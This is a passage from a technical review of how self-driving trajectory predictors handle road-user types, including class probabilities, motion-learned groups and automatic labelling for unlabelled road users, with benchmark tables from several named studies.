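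The Delft test set also contained vehicles travelling faster than 10 m/s, which was rare in the training set. Boekema and colleagues scored them separately and drew no conclusions about the designs from them, because the data were out-of-distribution. That was sensible for their question, but it means the gains above apply to familiar types moving at familiar speeds.

### The perception system's class probabilities

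A classifier usually produces a probability for every class, and most predictors discard all but the highest. In 2021, Ivanovic and colleagues proposed giving the predictor all the probabilities, and they knew of no earlier forecasting method that did so. They named their predictor HAICU, short for "heterogeneous-agent trajectory forecasting incorporating class uncertainty".

To see what the extra numbers can add, take an object that the classifier judges to be a cyclist with 50% probability, a pedestrian with 30% and a vehicle with 20%. It is moving along the edge of a road, and the planner needs the chance that it will cut across within three seconds. Suppose that, given this motion, the chance is 10% for a cyclist, 40% for a pedestrian and 1% for a vehicle. A predictor that receives only the top label, "cyclist", reports 10%. Weighting the classes by their probabilities gives

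$$0.5\times0.10+0.3\times0.40+0.2\times0.01=0.172$$

or about 17%. Now suppose that the next frame shifts the probabilities slightly, to 40% cyclist, 45% pedestrian and 15% vehicle. The top label changes to "pedestrian" and the first predictor's answer jumps from 10% to 40%. The weighted answer moves only from 17% to 22%. Probabilities therefore soften the label switches that did so much damage in the Uber crash, as long as the tracker keeps the object's history.

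At every time step, HAICU attaches the list (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to the object's position, velocity and acceleration and feeds all of it into a recurrent network, instead of calculating this weighted sum. It adds up the same information for nearby road users and encodes that too. It uses the combined encoding to estimate the probabilities of 25 unnamed behaviours that the network learns for itself. A decoder then produces a distribution of future paths for each behaviour. HAICU uses the same network and motion model for all road users. The motion model allows movement in any direction, because one built for cars would wrongly rule out sideways steps by an object that might be a pedestrian.

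Testing this required data in which the classifier was unsure. The Lyft probabilities were too close to 0 or 1 for this, so Ivanovic and colleagues released PUP ("Perceptual Uncertainty in Prediction"), the Tokyo dataset from the previous section. It has 1,637 ten-second scenes, 11 classes, and the unfiltered probabilities from a perception system in regular use. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0 when one class has all the probability and about 2.4 when all 11 are equally likely. Average entropy for cars was 1.10 in PUP and 0.00 in Lyft.

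They compared HAICU with Trajectron++, which has separate parts for each class, and with a version of HAICU that received only a one-hot label. The table gives the average error in metres over three seconds on PUP.

| Predictor | Bicycle | Car | Large vehicle | Motorcycle | Pedestrian | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| HAICU with one-hot label | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
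| HAICU with probabilities | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

HAICU's overall error was 13% lower than that of Trajectron++, but HAICU achieved more than half of that improvement with the one-hot label. That part comes from sharing one network among all classes and from other design changes. Replacing the label with probabilities reduced the error from 0.69 to 0.65 m, and only this reduction isolates the effect of the probabilities. On Lyft, where the probabilities added almost nothing to the label, the same change reduced the error from 0.44 to 0.43 m.

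Replacing the one-hot label with probabilities slightly raised HAICU's average error over the five named classes, from 0.59 m to 0.61 m, although the overall error fell. The overall figures match a plain average of six classes, in which the sixth, "unknown", counts as much as cars do. (For Trajectron++, whose error on unknown objects was 1.44 m, this average gives exactly 0.75 m.) The same arithmetic implies that HAICU's error on unknown objects fell from about 1.2 m to about 0.9 m when it received probabilities, and that this fall accounts for the whole overall gain.

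The improvement on unidentified objects may not mean that full class probabilities help with unseen types. PUP has only about 200 unidentified objects, and the perception system was almost certain that they were "unknown", with an average entropy of 0.05, so the one-hot version received nearly the same information about them as the full version did. The gain might come from the probabilities of their neighbours, from differences in what the two networks learned in training, or from chance. Ivanovic and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement in the likelihood that the predictor assigned to the true path, but on that score too, the named classes got slightly worse on average while the overall figure got better.

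Their tests with altered inputs give a clearer reason for optimism. When they replaced the probabilities in one scene with equal values for every class, the forecasts spread out. In another scene, they gradually changed a car's probabilities from "almost certainly a car" to equal values, and the forecast widened smoothly. A predictor should respond this way to an object that the classifier can't identify, since a wide forecast is a reason to plan for more distance from the object.

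Whether an unseen type would trigger this response depends on the classifier. It may label a mobility scooter "motorcycle" with 95% probability, which gives HAICU nearly the same input as a wrong label. Even well-spread probabilities cover only the classes on the list. In the example above, no set of weights can produce a crossing chance above 40%, the highest value for any single class, so none can represent a loose dog with a 60% chance of running across the road. HAICU's network could exceed this limit because it doesn't compute the weighted sum, but it has no training examples that would teach it to do so.

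Ivanovic and colleagues also tried a version that does compute the sum, with one output for each class, weighted by that class's probability. Its overall error on PUP was 0.84 m, worse than Trajectron++'s. They think the outputs interfered with each other because, during training, several of them had to fit the same path whenever the class was uncertain.

The Tokyo results seem to conflict with those from Delft, where separate parts for each class worked best. Label quality could explain part of this. Human annotators labelled the road users in the Delft test set, so each one reached the right part of the model. In Tokyo, the labels came from the perception system, and a mislabelled object goes to a network trained on a different class. The Delft design also had separate maps. The conflict is only partial, because Trajectron++ was clearly the best of the three on Tokyo's pedestrians.

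### Groups learned from motion

A class name is only a rough guide to movement. Pedestrians include commuters and joggers, and a slow cyclist can move much like a fast runner. Both de Almeida and colleagues and Boekema and colleagues end by proposing to group road users by how they move. Li, Katsigiannis and colleagues (2025), in *BP-SGCN*, built a predictor on this idea. An algorithm sorts road users into groups using only their observed motion, and the predictor uses the group number instead of a class label. Li and colleagues call this number a behavioural pseudo-label. Unlike the pseudo-labels for boxes and tracks described earlier, it identifies a style of movement and doesn't help to find the object.

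The method starts by reducing each observed path to two numbers per time step. With $v_t$ as the velocity at step $t$, they are

$$\cos\theta_t=\frac{v_t\cdot v_{t-1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t-1}\rVert},\qquad |a_t|=\lVert v_t-v_{t-1}\rVert$$

The first value measures turning and is 1 for straight-line motion, 0 for a right-angled turn and −1 for a reversal. The second is the size of the change in velocity. A recurrent encoder learns to compress the sequence of these pairs into a short list of numbers by reconstructing the sequence from that list. Paths with similar turning and acceleration should therefore have similar lists.

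Next, the algorithm sorts the lists into $k$ groups. A standard method, k-means, picks the initial centres. If a road user's list lies at distance $d_j$ from the centre of group $j$, the probability that it belongs to that group is

$$q_j=\frac{(1+d_j)^{-1}}{\sum_{m=1}^{k}(1+d_m)^{-1}}$$

Training then sharpens these probabilities. Each road user's target probabilities are roughly the squares of its current ones, rescaled to add up to one and adjusted so that large groups don't absorb everything. With three groups of equal size, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% get targets of 78%, 20% and 2%. Training adjusts both the encoder and the centres to bring the probabilities closer to these targets, which separates the groups more clearly.

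The system then chooses one group and encodes it as a one-hot vector, just as it would a class label. It attaches this vector to the road user's velocity at each step and passes both to a graph network, which models how road users influence each other. The network also receives a possible destination for each road user.

In the last stage, the system trains the grouping and the forecasting together to minimize the sum of the clustering error and the prediction error. Ordinary training cannot pass corrections back through the choice of a single group, because that choice is discrete. The system therefore picks a single group when it makes a forecast but uses a smooth approximation, called Gumbel-Softmax, when it calculates the corrections, so that prediction errors can also change the groups.

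#### Results on Stanford Drone and Argoverse 1

On Stanford Drone, with all six classes included, BP-SGCN had a minADE of 6.94 pixels and a minFDE of 9.57. VNAGT, the best competing method that used true class labels, had 9.67 and 17.22. V²-Net, which uses images of the scene but no class labels, came much closer to BP-SGCN, with 7.12 and 11.39. These errors are for the best of 20 forecasts, so they are not comparable with the single-forecast errors of around 34 pixels in the study by de Almeida and colleagues.

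The predictor with learned groups outperforms VNAGT, which uses true labels, but the two also differ in architecture. An ablation, in which researchers remove or change one component at a time, shows how much the architecture matters. With a single group, every road user gets the same pseudo-label, so the label carries no information.

| Version, Stanford Drone | minADE (pixels) | minFDE (pixels) |
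|---|---|---|
| VNAGT, with true class labels | 9.67 | 17.22 |
| BP-SGCN, one group | 7.26 | 10.03 |
| BP-SGCN, three groups | 7.11 | 9.81 |
| BP-SGCN, six groups | 6.94 | 9.57 |
| BP-SGCN, twelve groups | 7.58 | 10.92 |
| Six groups, from k-means only | 7.52 | 10.50 |
| Six groups, as probabilities instead of one-hot | 7.65 | 10.85 |
| Six groups, not trained together with the forecasts | 10.82 | 15.32 |

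BP-SGCN beat VNAGT by a wide margin even without pseudo-labels, keeping about 88% of its advantage in minADE and 94% in minFDE. Adding pseudo-labels lowered both errors by between 4% and 5%. This effect is small but real, since minADE varied by only about 0.07 pixels over ten repeated runs.

*Multiclass-SGCN* (Li, Katsigiannis and Shum, 2022), an earlier predictor from the same laboratory, allows a fairer comparison with true labels. It used a related graph network and the same dataset, and was tested with and without class labels. Adding the labels reduced minADE from 15.32 to 14.36 pixels, or 6%, and minFDE from 26.39 to 25.99, or 1.5%. Learned groups and true labels therefore brought gains of a similar size, each within its own architecture. Showing which is better would require testing both in the same predictor.

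The lower rows of the table show that training the groups separately from the forecasts produced far higher error than using no groups at all. The k-means groups and the group probabilities also did worse than a single group. Motion-based groups therefore do not always help, and poor ones increase the error. The groups that did help had been adjusted to suit the forecasts, so they were fitted to the types in the training data. Li (2026), in *Spatial-Temporal Graph Representation Learning for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, notes that the groups do not correspond to the true classes. The choice of six groups for a dataset with six classes therefore does not mean that the method rediscovered those classes.

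The apparent effect is larger on Argoverse 1, the predecessor of Argoverse 2. BP-SGCN's errors there were 0.69 m and 1.15 m, against 0.79 m and 1.26 m for NLNI, the only method in the comparison that used labels. But those labels contain very little information about type. They separate the recording vehicle, the one vehicle chosen for forecasting, and "others", which may be vehicles, pedestrians or bicycles. The result therefore doesn't show whether groups can replace a label such as "cyclist". Another method without labels also had a slightly lower minFDE than BP-SGCN, at 1.12 m.

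In the Argoverse ablation, going from one group to six cut minADE from 0.86 to 0.69 m (20%) and minFDE from 1.63 to 1.15 m (29%). Groups would plausibly help more where the data mix types without naming them. But Li and colleagues ran this ablation on part of the dataset with a simplified set-up, and its six-group result is identical to the full experiment's. It is therefore unclear whether the one-group and six-group versions trained on the same data, so the Stanford Drone ablation is better evidence of how much groups help.

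#### What the groups can and cannot separate

The two motion features leave out speed. Someone walking in a straight line at a steady 1.4 m/s and someone riding an e-scooter in a straight line at a steady 6 m/s both have $\cos\theta_t=1$ and $|a_t|=0$ at every step. The encoder receives the same sequence for both, so it has no basis for putting them in different groups. Li and colleagues left out velocity because it depends on the direction of travel, but speed does not, so they could have included it.

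The graph network still receives each road user's velocity, so it can forecast a faster path for the scooter even though the scooter and the walker share a group. Grouping them may even be reasonable, since both will probably keep going straight. But the walker can stop or turn around within a step, while the scooter needs several metres. A true label could convey that difference, but this pseudo-label can't until one of them brakes or turns. The formula for $\cos\theta_t$ is also undefined for a road user who is standing still, so motion-based groups are least informative about the pedestrian at the kerb, for whom a label would help most.

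The method always assigns an unseen type to one of the existing groups. Suppose there are three groups, and a familiar road user lies at distances of 0.5, 9 and 10 from their centres. The formula gives group probabilities of 78%, 12% and 11%. A horse and rider far from every centre, at distances of 9, 10 and 11, would get 36%, 33% and 30%. Such nearly equal probabilities are a useful sign of an unfamiliar type, but the one-hot step discards them and assigns 100% to a single group. Keeping the probabilities made the forecasts worse on familiar types, as the table shows. A designer could give the predictor the one-hot group and send the probabilities to a separate warning system, though Li and colleagues did not try this.

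An unfamiliar appearance can't affect which group an unseen type of road user is put in, which is a clear advantage over a class label. A mobility scooter that accelerates and turns like a slow cyclist can share a group with slow cyclists even if the camera system labels it a pedestrian. This advantage should shrink as the motion becomes less familiar. Li and colleagues list abrupt changes of direction, erratic paths and crowded scenes as failure cases for BP-SGCN, and a loose dog could combine all three.

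#### Using groups only during training

Groups can also be used only during training. *Context-free Self-Conditioned GAN for Trajectory Forecasting* (De Almeida, Gutierrez Maestro and Mozos, 2026; first presented in 2022) uses a GAN to find them. In a GAN, one network generates paths and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. To do this, the discriminator has to learn features of real motion, and the method groups paths by those features. It then trains an ordinary predictor with more emphasis on the groups with the largest errors.

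For Argoverse, the training set had 2,600 paths from each of two main categories and only 526 from "others". The best average error for "others" fell from 1.815 to 1.789 m, or 1.4%, while the overall error did not improve. When the predictor was given the correct group for each test path, the overall error dropped to 1.785 m, against 1.927 m with the dataset's own labels. But the groups are derived from whole paths, including the future part, so they partly reveal the answer, and this version could not run in a vehicle. The practical version receives no group while driving, so it handles an unseen type as any predictor without type information would, except that its training emphasized unusual motion.

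*INTENT* (2025) learns groups of intentions, such as turning left or right, by pulling similar paths together and pushing different ones apart during training. In most cases, its errors were highest when it trained without the two objectives that create these groups. This again supports grouping for familiar road users, and unfamiliar types can at least make some of the same movements, such as a left turn.

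### No type information

In most of these tests, leaving out type made predictions for familiar road users only slightly less accurate. On Stanford Drone, the loss ranged from none for the LSTM to about 6% in minADE for Multiclass-SGCN. *ParkDiffusion* (2025), a predictor for car parks, also improved only a little with type added. The Delft study suggests a larger loss where the predictor uses a detailed map, although part of the improvement it found with type probably came from better maps for cyclists and pedestrians.

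Leaving out class labels may hurt predictions more than minADE suggests, because that metric counts only the best forecast. Li, Katsigiannis and Shum also measured the average error over all 20 forecasts, which was 26.29 pixels without class labels and 22.87 with them. That 13% reduction is about twice the reduction for the best forecast. The labels seem to have helped mainly by removing implausible paths. This would matter for a planner that has to avoid every likely path, which might otherwise brake for a car because the predictor gave it a path that moves sideways like a pedestrian.

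A predictor without labels also doesn't treat all types equally. In effect, it weighs the known types by how often each one moved in the observed way during training. If $x$ is the observed motion and surroundings, $y$ the future path and $k$ a type, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,k)$$

This is the same weighted sum as in the cyclist example, except that the weights come from the training data instead of the classifier. In PUP, about 82% of the road users were cars. A slow object in the road could therefore get a forecast typical of a slow car, because the training data contained so many cars. The mobility scooter avoids a wrong label, but its forecast still combines the typical motion of other types.

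Removing the label usually leaves some information about type. The size of a tracked box distinguishes a lorry from a pedestrian, and its heading suggests which way a car can move. A designer who wants to remove type completely has to decide whether to remove these too. Keeping the size is probably sensible, because it is a measurement of the object and does not depend on a list of classes, but heading can mislead, as the towed pickup showed.

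Under all four options, the predictor still depends on the detector. The detector may fail to recognise categories it never saw in training, as *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out.

Ordinary benchmark scores will tend to favour labels, however the labels affect forecasts for types not seen in training. Suppose the error without a label is the same for familiar and unfamiliar types, and adding a label lowers it by 6% for familiar types but doubles it for unfamiliar ones. The label still improves the average unless unfamiliar types make up more than about 5.7% of road users ($0.06/1.06$), and on most streets they are much rarer than that. A developer who picks the input with the best average score would therefore keep the label, even if it doubled the error for wheelchair users. Only separate scores for types left out of training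 would show the problem.

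## Making training data for road users nobody has labelled

A predictor trains on tracks, and a track exists only if a person or an algorithm has put a box around the road user in successive frames. A recording may contain thousands of lidar points from a horse, but if the horse was never boxed, the predictor gets no history to start from and no future to check its forecast against. Removing class labels from the input doesn't change this. The horse is also missing from the surroundings of other road users in the training data, so a car that slows down behind it seems to slow down for no reason. Detector training normally treats whatever lies outside the boxes as background, so an unboxed horse also becomes an example of something the detector should ignore.

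Most sources of tracks start from a list of classes. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, reports that human annotators drew boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs in its lidar scans. In the automatic process that Ettinger and colleagues used for Waymo's larger motion dataset, the tracker receives only objects that the detector proposes.

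Automatic labelling produces much more data about types of road user that somebody has already listed, but it does not by itself add new types. The labelling algorithm in *LabelFormer* (2023) refines an object's entire track at once, but it first has to learn from human labels. *4DLidarOpen* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines automatic and human labelling in a new dataset from Beijing, and its tracks cover five categories.

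### Finding road users by their motion

*Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (Najibi, Ji and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) describes an early method for labelling road users without a fixed list of classes. The method uses lidar alone and needs no human labels, because a group of points moving together through a street is probably a road user, whatever its type.

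The process starts by removing things that don't move. It fits a nearly horizontal plane to the ground and deletes the points near it. It then compares each scan with earlier ones and deletes points that appear to have moved at less than 20 cm/s. About 97% of the points deleted in this second step were actually static, but the step found only 62% of all static points. Missing some static points is a sensible trade-off, because later steps can still filter out a leftover piece of wall but can't recover a pedestrian deleted by mistake.

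Next, the process estimates how each remaining point moved. Lidar points have no identity that carries over from one scan to the next, so the motion has to be inferred from the shapes they form. The method splits the points into separate clumps and fits a small neural network to each clump. For a clump $C_t$, the network gives every point $p$ a displacement $f_p$, chosen to minimise

$$\sum_{p\in C_t} d(p+f_p,\;C_{t+1})\;+\;B\;+\;\frac{0.1}{|C_t|}\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2$$

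Here $C_{t+1}$ is the set of nearby points in the next scan, and $d$ measures how far a shifted point lands from them. $B$ is the same matching error calculated backwards in time. The last term penalises differences in motion between points in the same clump. An earlier method fitted one network to the whole scene, but it underestimated the speed of fast vehicles and predicted motion for stationary buildings. Najibi and colleagues suspect that fitting fast and slow objects together gave the network contradictory targets.

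Their average error was 1.7 cm per point, compared with 45.5 cm for the earlier method. This average makes the result look better than it is, since most lidar points belong to the background. When they sorted points into speed bands, the overlap between estimated and true membership (1 is perfect) was 0.99 for speeds below 3 m/s, but only 0.44 to 0.61 in the faster bands.

The process then keeps only points moving faster than 1 m/s and groups them twice, once by position and once by motion. Two points belong to the same object only if they are in the same group both times. If two people pass each other on a narrow pavement, their points may form one group by position, but their opposite motions separate them.

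The method draws the smallest box that is aligned with an object's average motion and contains all its visible points. For the towed pickup that Waymo's software mispredicted in 2023, this rule would have set the heading along the road, the pickup's actual direction of travel. However, the tow truck and the pickup were close together and moving at the same velocity, so the method would probably have put both in one box.

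To build tracks, the process moves each box forward by its estimated motion and matches it with the boxes in the next scan. It drops very short tracks, which removes many false objects.

The last step completes the object's shape. A single scan shows only the sides that face the sensor, so the centre of a box fitted tightly around the visible points shifts as the viewing angle changes, and a predictor could mistake this shift for real motion. The process takes the scan with the most points on the object and aligns the other scans with it, trying 25 starting positions for each. It then fits one box around the combined points and copies that box back into every scan. Ordinary detectors and predictors can then train on the finished boxes and tracks. Other methods output the motion estimate itself, without any boxes.

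#### How good the labels were

Najibi and colleagues compared their automatic boxes with human-labelled ones, counting a box as correct if its overlap with a human box was at least 0.4. Overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. In the supplement to *Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, they report that 69% of the automatic boxes were correct and that the process found 50% of the objects.

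The first figure may make the process look slightly worse than it is. In one scene, the process detected a stroller that a pedestrian was pushing. The human labels had no class for strollers and therefore no box, so even a perfect box would have counted as an error. The second figure is more worrying, especially if the missing half consists mainly of small, slow or distant road users, because a predictor would then train on an unrepresentative sample.

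A detector can partly correct for bad labels. Detection studies usually report average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The automatic labels scored 36.9, but a detector trained on them scored 42.1. Najibi and colleagues explain that the detector could learn a consistent pattern from the boxes around real road users but not from the false boxes. Without the motion estimates, the same process produced a detector that scored only 9.6.

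### Withholding the labels for one category

The Waymo Open Dataset has no human labels for unusual types of road user, so Najibi and colleagues could not score the method on them. Instead, they merged pedestrians and cyclists into one category, vulnerable road users, and withheld the human labels for either that category or vehicles. They then trained models with and without automatic labels for the withheld category.

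For prediction, the researchers used 625 training sequences and 172 validation sequences with map information. The predictor, MultiPath++, received one second of history and returned six possible paths over the next eight seconds. They scored it on human-labelled tracks from the validation sequences. The table gives average precision for detection and distances in metres for prediction.

| Human labels | Automatic labels | Vehicle detection | Vulnerable-road-user detection | minADE | minFDE |
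|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | none | 97.5 | 0.0 | 2.12 | 5.93 |
| Vehicles | vulnerable road users | 97.5 | 20.8 | 1.89 | 4.79 |
| Vulnerable road users | none | 0.0 | 88.7 | 9.53 | 22.31 |
| Vulnerable road users | vehicles | 65.4 | 88.7 | 2.15 | 5.55 |

The detector scored zero on categories it had no labels for. Automatic labels raised the score to 65.4 for vehicles, about two thirds of the score with human labels, but only to 20.8 for vulnerable road users.

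Box size probably explains part of this difference. The automatic boxes tend to be too large, because the shape-completion step collects stray points. If a box is half a metre too long and half a metre too wide, its overlap with the true box, seen from above, is 0.72 for a car measuring 4.5 by 2 m but only 0.38 for a pedestrian measuring 0.8 by 0.8 m, which would count as a miss at the 0.4 threshold. Rarity also matters. In one example, the automatic labels included a cyclist, but the detector trained on them was not confident enough to report one, because cyclists were much less common than cars and pedestrians.

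Prediction improved in both cases. When the human labels covered only vulnerable road users, adding automatic vehicle labels cut minFDE by 75%, from 22.31 to 5.55 m. When the human labels covered only vehicles, adding automatic labels for vulnerable road users cut minFDE by 19%, from 5.93 to 4.79 m.

#### Why learning from vehicles transferred better

The predictor trained only on vehicles had less than a third of the error of the one trained only on vulnerable road users. Najibi and colleagues attribute this to speed. Vehicles often move slowly in queues and near junctions, so a vehicle dataset includes plenty of motion somewhat like walking or cycling, but a dataset of pedestrians and cyclists includes nothing like a car at full speed.

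The metric also widens the gap. A car at 12 m/s covers 96 m in eight seconds. If a predictor was trained only on speeds up to 6 m/s and forecasts 6 m/s, its forecast falls 48 m short. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers only 11 m in the same time, so even a forecast that the pedestrian will stand still is off by only that distance. The predictor trained on vehicles could therefore predict pedestrian motion quite badly with little effect on its score.

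The illustrated examples suggest that the predictor poorly predicted the motion of road users missing from its human-labelled training data. With human labels for vehicles only, it predicted fast, vehicle-like paths for vulnerable road users. With labels for vulnerable road users only, it underestimated the speed of vehicles, predicted paths that did not follow the road, and in one case predicted that a vehicle would travel along a pedestrian crossing. Training with the automatic labels corrected these errors in the scenes shown.

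The table has one prediction score for all road users, so it doesn't show how much the forecasts for the withheld category improved. It also has no predictor trained on human labels for both categories, so it doesn't show how much less accurate predictions still are with automatic labels. The researchers scored the predictor on human-labelled tracks, so the test doesn't include the detector's errors. In a vehicle, a detector that scores 20.8 on vulnerable road users would often miss them, and the predictor would then have nothing to forecast.

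Once the automatic labels are added, the withheld category is no longer an unseen type, because the predictor has trained on its motion. The experiment therefore shows that a type of road user can be included in the training data without being named, but not that a predictor can forecast a type that never appeared in any recording.

#### Which road users the motion rule misses

The 1 m/s threshold excludes anyone slower, such as a person using a walking frame at 0.8 m/s or a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. Tracks made this way probably contain few examples of someone standing still and then setting off, which is one of the movements a planner most needs to anticipate. Lowering the threshold would include more of these people, but Najibi and colleagues chose 1 m/s to keep out background noise.

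The rule also can't separate objects that move together. It merged the stroller with the pedestrian pushing it, and would presumably do the same with a wheelchair and someone pushing it. Merging them may do little harm while they stay together, and a designer would want a horse and rider merged. A dog on a lead is a harder case, because the dog can stop or run sideways within a second.

Better sensors might improve the motion estimate. The dataset from Qian and colleagues includes data from a newer kind of lidar that measures how fast each point is moving towards or away from the sensor. They report that these measurements improved forecasting and planning, especially around vulnerable road users and fast-moving objects. But if an object moves at speed $v$ at an angle $\psi$ to the line of sight, the sensor measures only $v\cos\psi$. For a pedestrian crossing directly in front of the vehicle,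 $\psi$ is close to 90° and the measured speed is close to zero. A labelling process would still have to estimate sideways motion by comparing scans.

The withheld categories were the most common ones on the road. Hiding their labels simulates a missing class, but it doesn't reproduce the shortage of data for a rare one. A predictor can learn how cars move from thousands of unlabelled examples, but a dataset may contain only three mobility scooters. If a detector had low confidence on cyclists because they were relatively uncommon, its confidence on scooters would probably be even lower.

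### Later automatic labelling

Much of the later work has also tried to name the objects in automatically generated boxes. Open-vocabulary detection finds objects that match a written description, such as "mobility scooter", rather than only those on a fixed list of classes. Waymo's follow-up, *Unsupervised 3D Perception with 2D Vision-Language Distillation for Autonomous Driving* (2023), adds knowledge from models trained on images and text to the automatic labelling. *OpenBox* (2025) also labels boxes automatically, but it sets their size using the typical object size for each category, which is not available for a category nobody anticipated.

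These methods target detection, so their results bear only indirectly on forecasting. The tests also use ordinary categories. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026), for example, evaluates detection on Waymo's three categories and nuScenes' ten.

Tracks can be unusable even when the detector is good. *NOVA* (2026) presents a tracker for categories that are new to the system. On nuScenes, it raised a standard tracking score for new categories from 2.2 to 22.4, where 100 would be perfect. At 22.4, the tracks would still often break off or jump from one object to another, and a predictor trained on them would learn from these faulty histories. With noisier detections, the score fell below zero, because the metric also deducts for false objects.

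In *PPT*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence that rough automatic tracks can be useful for prediction. They ran nine existing detectors and their variants on recordings from nuScenes, Waymo and Argoverse 2, and linked the detections with simple trackers. This gave them 8.6 million tracks, often several slightly different ones for the same vehicle. They trained a predictor on these tracks and then, in most experiments, trained it further on human-labelled ones.

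The automatic tracks helped most when human labels were scarce. On Waymo, with 10% of the human-labelled tracks, they reduced minFDE from 0.64 to 0.42 m, matching a predictor trained from scratch on all the human labels. On nuScenes, combining automatic tracks with 10% of the human labels gave better results than using all the human labels alone. On Argoverse 2, the same combination did worse than all the human labels alone, at 0.76 m against 0.64 m. When all the human labels were available, adding the automatic tracks reduced minFDE by 4% on Waymo, 3% on Argoverse 2 and 19% on nuScenes.

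Automatic tracks from the test dataset also trained a better predictor than human labels from other datasets. On nuScenes, a predictor trained only on automatic nuScenes tracks had a minFDE of 0.79 m, compared with 0.88 m for one trained on human labels from Argoverse 2 and 1.15 m for one trained on human labels from Waymo.

Another result is more relevant to driving, where the predictor has to work with imperfect tracks. In a test on Argoverse 2 with histories from a real detector and tracker, minFDE was 4.81 m after training on human labels and 1.43 m after training on automatic tracks alone. Training on noisy tracks seems to have helped the predictor handle noisy histories. Smoothing and cleaning the automatic tracks made them less useful for training, raising average minFDE in the main tests from 0.54 to 0.57 m.

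This is encouraging for Waymo's approach, whose boxes are also noisy, but Xu and colleagues did not test tracks found by motion alone. Their tracks differed from human-labelled ones by less than half a metre on average, and all came from detectors trained on a fixed set of classes. Most of the experiments covered only four-wheeled vehicles. When they included all ten Argoverse 2 classes, minFDE improved by only 1.7%, and they gave no separate figures for the rare classes. The method makes training cheaper for types of road user that a detector is already trained to recognise. A mobility scooter would enter the data only if a detector misclassified it as one of those types.

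### Learning one new class at a time

The alternative is to name and label new types of road user, but reduce the work this takes. *Open-World Motion Forecasting* (Schischka, Gosala and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with OMEN, a method that forecasts directly from camera images and learns new classes in steps. Each step uses human labels for only the classes introduced in that step.

The main difficulty is that a system can forget earlier classes when it is trained on new ones. Suppose a system can detect cars and its developers want to add buses. The new training images also show cars, but only the buses are labelled with boxes, so the cars count as background and the system learns to ignore them. In a test that added seven classes one after another, a system with no protection against forgetting ended up scoring zero on all six earlier classes.

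OMEN's main defence is to have the old system label the old classes in the new images. These pseudo-labels need future positions as well as boxes. The obvious source would be the old system's own forecasts, but the labelling happens after recording, when later images are already available. OMEN therefore uses the positions at which the old system detects each object in those later images. For cars, this raised the final score from 18.2 to 27.3. (The score, out of 100, combines detection with forecasting, so an undetected object counts against the system.)

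The old system also becomes overconfident as steps accumulate and starts to label objects that aren't there. To filter these out, OMEN gives the names of the old classes to an image model, Grounded SAM 2, which marks the pixels belonging to each class. OMEN then projects several points from each pseudo-labelled object onto the images and accepts the object if more than half of them land on pixels marked as the matching class in at least one camera. Most unmatched objects stay in the training data with a weight of zero, so the system doesn't learn to treat them as either real objects or background.

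The final defence is replay, which means training again on a few old sequences with their original labels. OMEN stores only 30 and chooses those with the most varied motion. Inside the network, a list of numbers $q_j$ represents the motion of each object $j$. If $\bar q_c$ is the average for class $c$, a sequence's score for that class is

$$s_c=\sum_{j\in c}\lVert q_j-\bar q_c\rVert^2$$

The formula adds up the differences instead of averaging them, so it favours scenes with many objects in unusual motion over scenes with only one such object. Storing six sequences instead of 30 lowered the average score only from 15.6 to 14.9.

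#### Results on old and new classes

The seven-class test used nuScenes and started with cars, then added pedestrians, trucks, trailers, motorcycles, bicycles and buses, in that order. The table gives the combined detection and forecasting score after the last step.

| Training | Cars | Pedestrians | Buses | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | 32.8 | 25.7 | 18.3 | 19.9 |
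| One at a time, no protection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 | 1.8 |
| One at a time, OMEN | 30.0 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

OMEN retained most of what it had learned about cars but did much worse on pedestrians than a model trained on everything together. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OMEN, which had at most 300 sequences per step, while the jointly trained model had all 700 with every label.

On Argoverse 2, Schischka and colleagues started with 20 classes and added six over three steps. OMEN scored 31.8 on the old classes and 20.5 on the new ones, compared with 32.6 and 24.3 for joint training. OMEN therefore preserved old classes better than it learned new ones.

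The choice of classes limits how far this result applies to unfamiliar road users. Wheelchairs, dogs, strollers and wheeled devices were among the first 20 classes, so the system had labels for them from the start. The six later classes included bollards and trailers carrying message boards, whose motion hardly needs predicting. Riders of wheeled devices come closest to an unfamiliar road user, but their result is part of the combined score for the new classes.

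Schischka and colleagues also tested whether the forecaster needs to learn new classes. They trained it on cars, froze it, and then trained only the detector on the other classes. For pedestrians, the frozen version scored 10.8, compared with 15.8 for OMEN. They conclude that a class-agnostic forecaster learns something useful about similar types of road user but fails on very different ones.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The forecasting part had trained on a single class, whereas a class-agnostic predictor would normally train on the motion of every available type. The detector also kept changing the internal features it passed to the frozen part. Schischka and colleagues acknowledge that this made the forecasts for cars worse too, so some of the loss on pedestrians may have the same cause. In both this experiment and Waymo's, though, motion learned from vehicles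 carried over only partly to pedestrians.

### Cost, delay and coverage

| | Waymo's motion-based labels | Tracks from existing detectors | OMEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for a new type | none | none for the tracks, but the detector must know the type | boxes and tracks in up to 300 sequences |
| When the predictor can learn it | at the next training run after it appears in recordings | after the detector has learned it | after people identify the type, label it and retrain |
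| Types covered | those recorded moving faster than 1 m/s, if the process finds them | those on the detector's list | those added so far |

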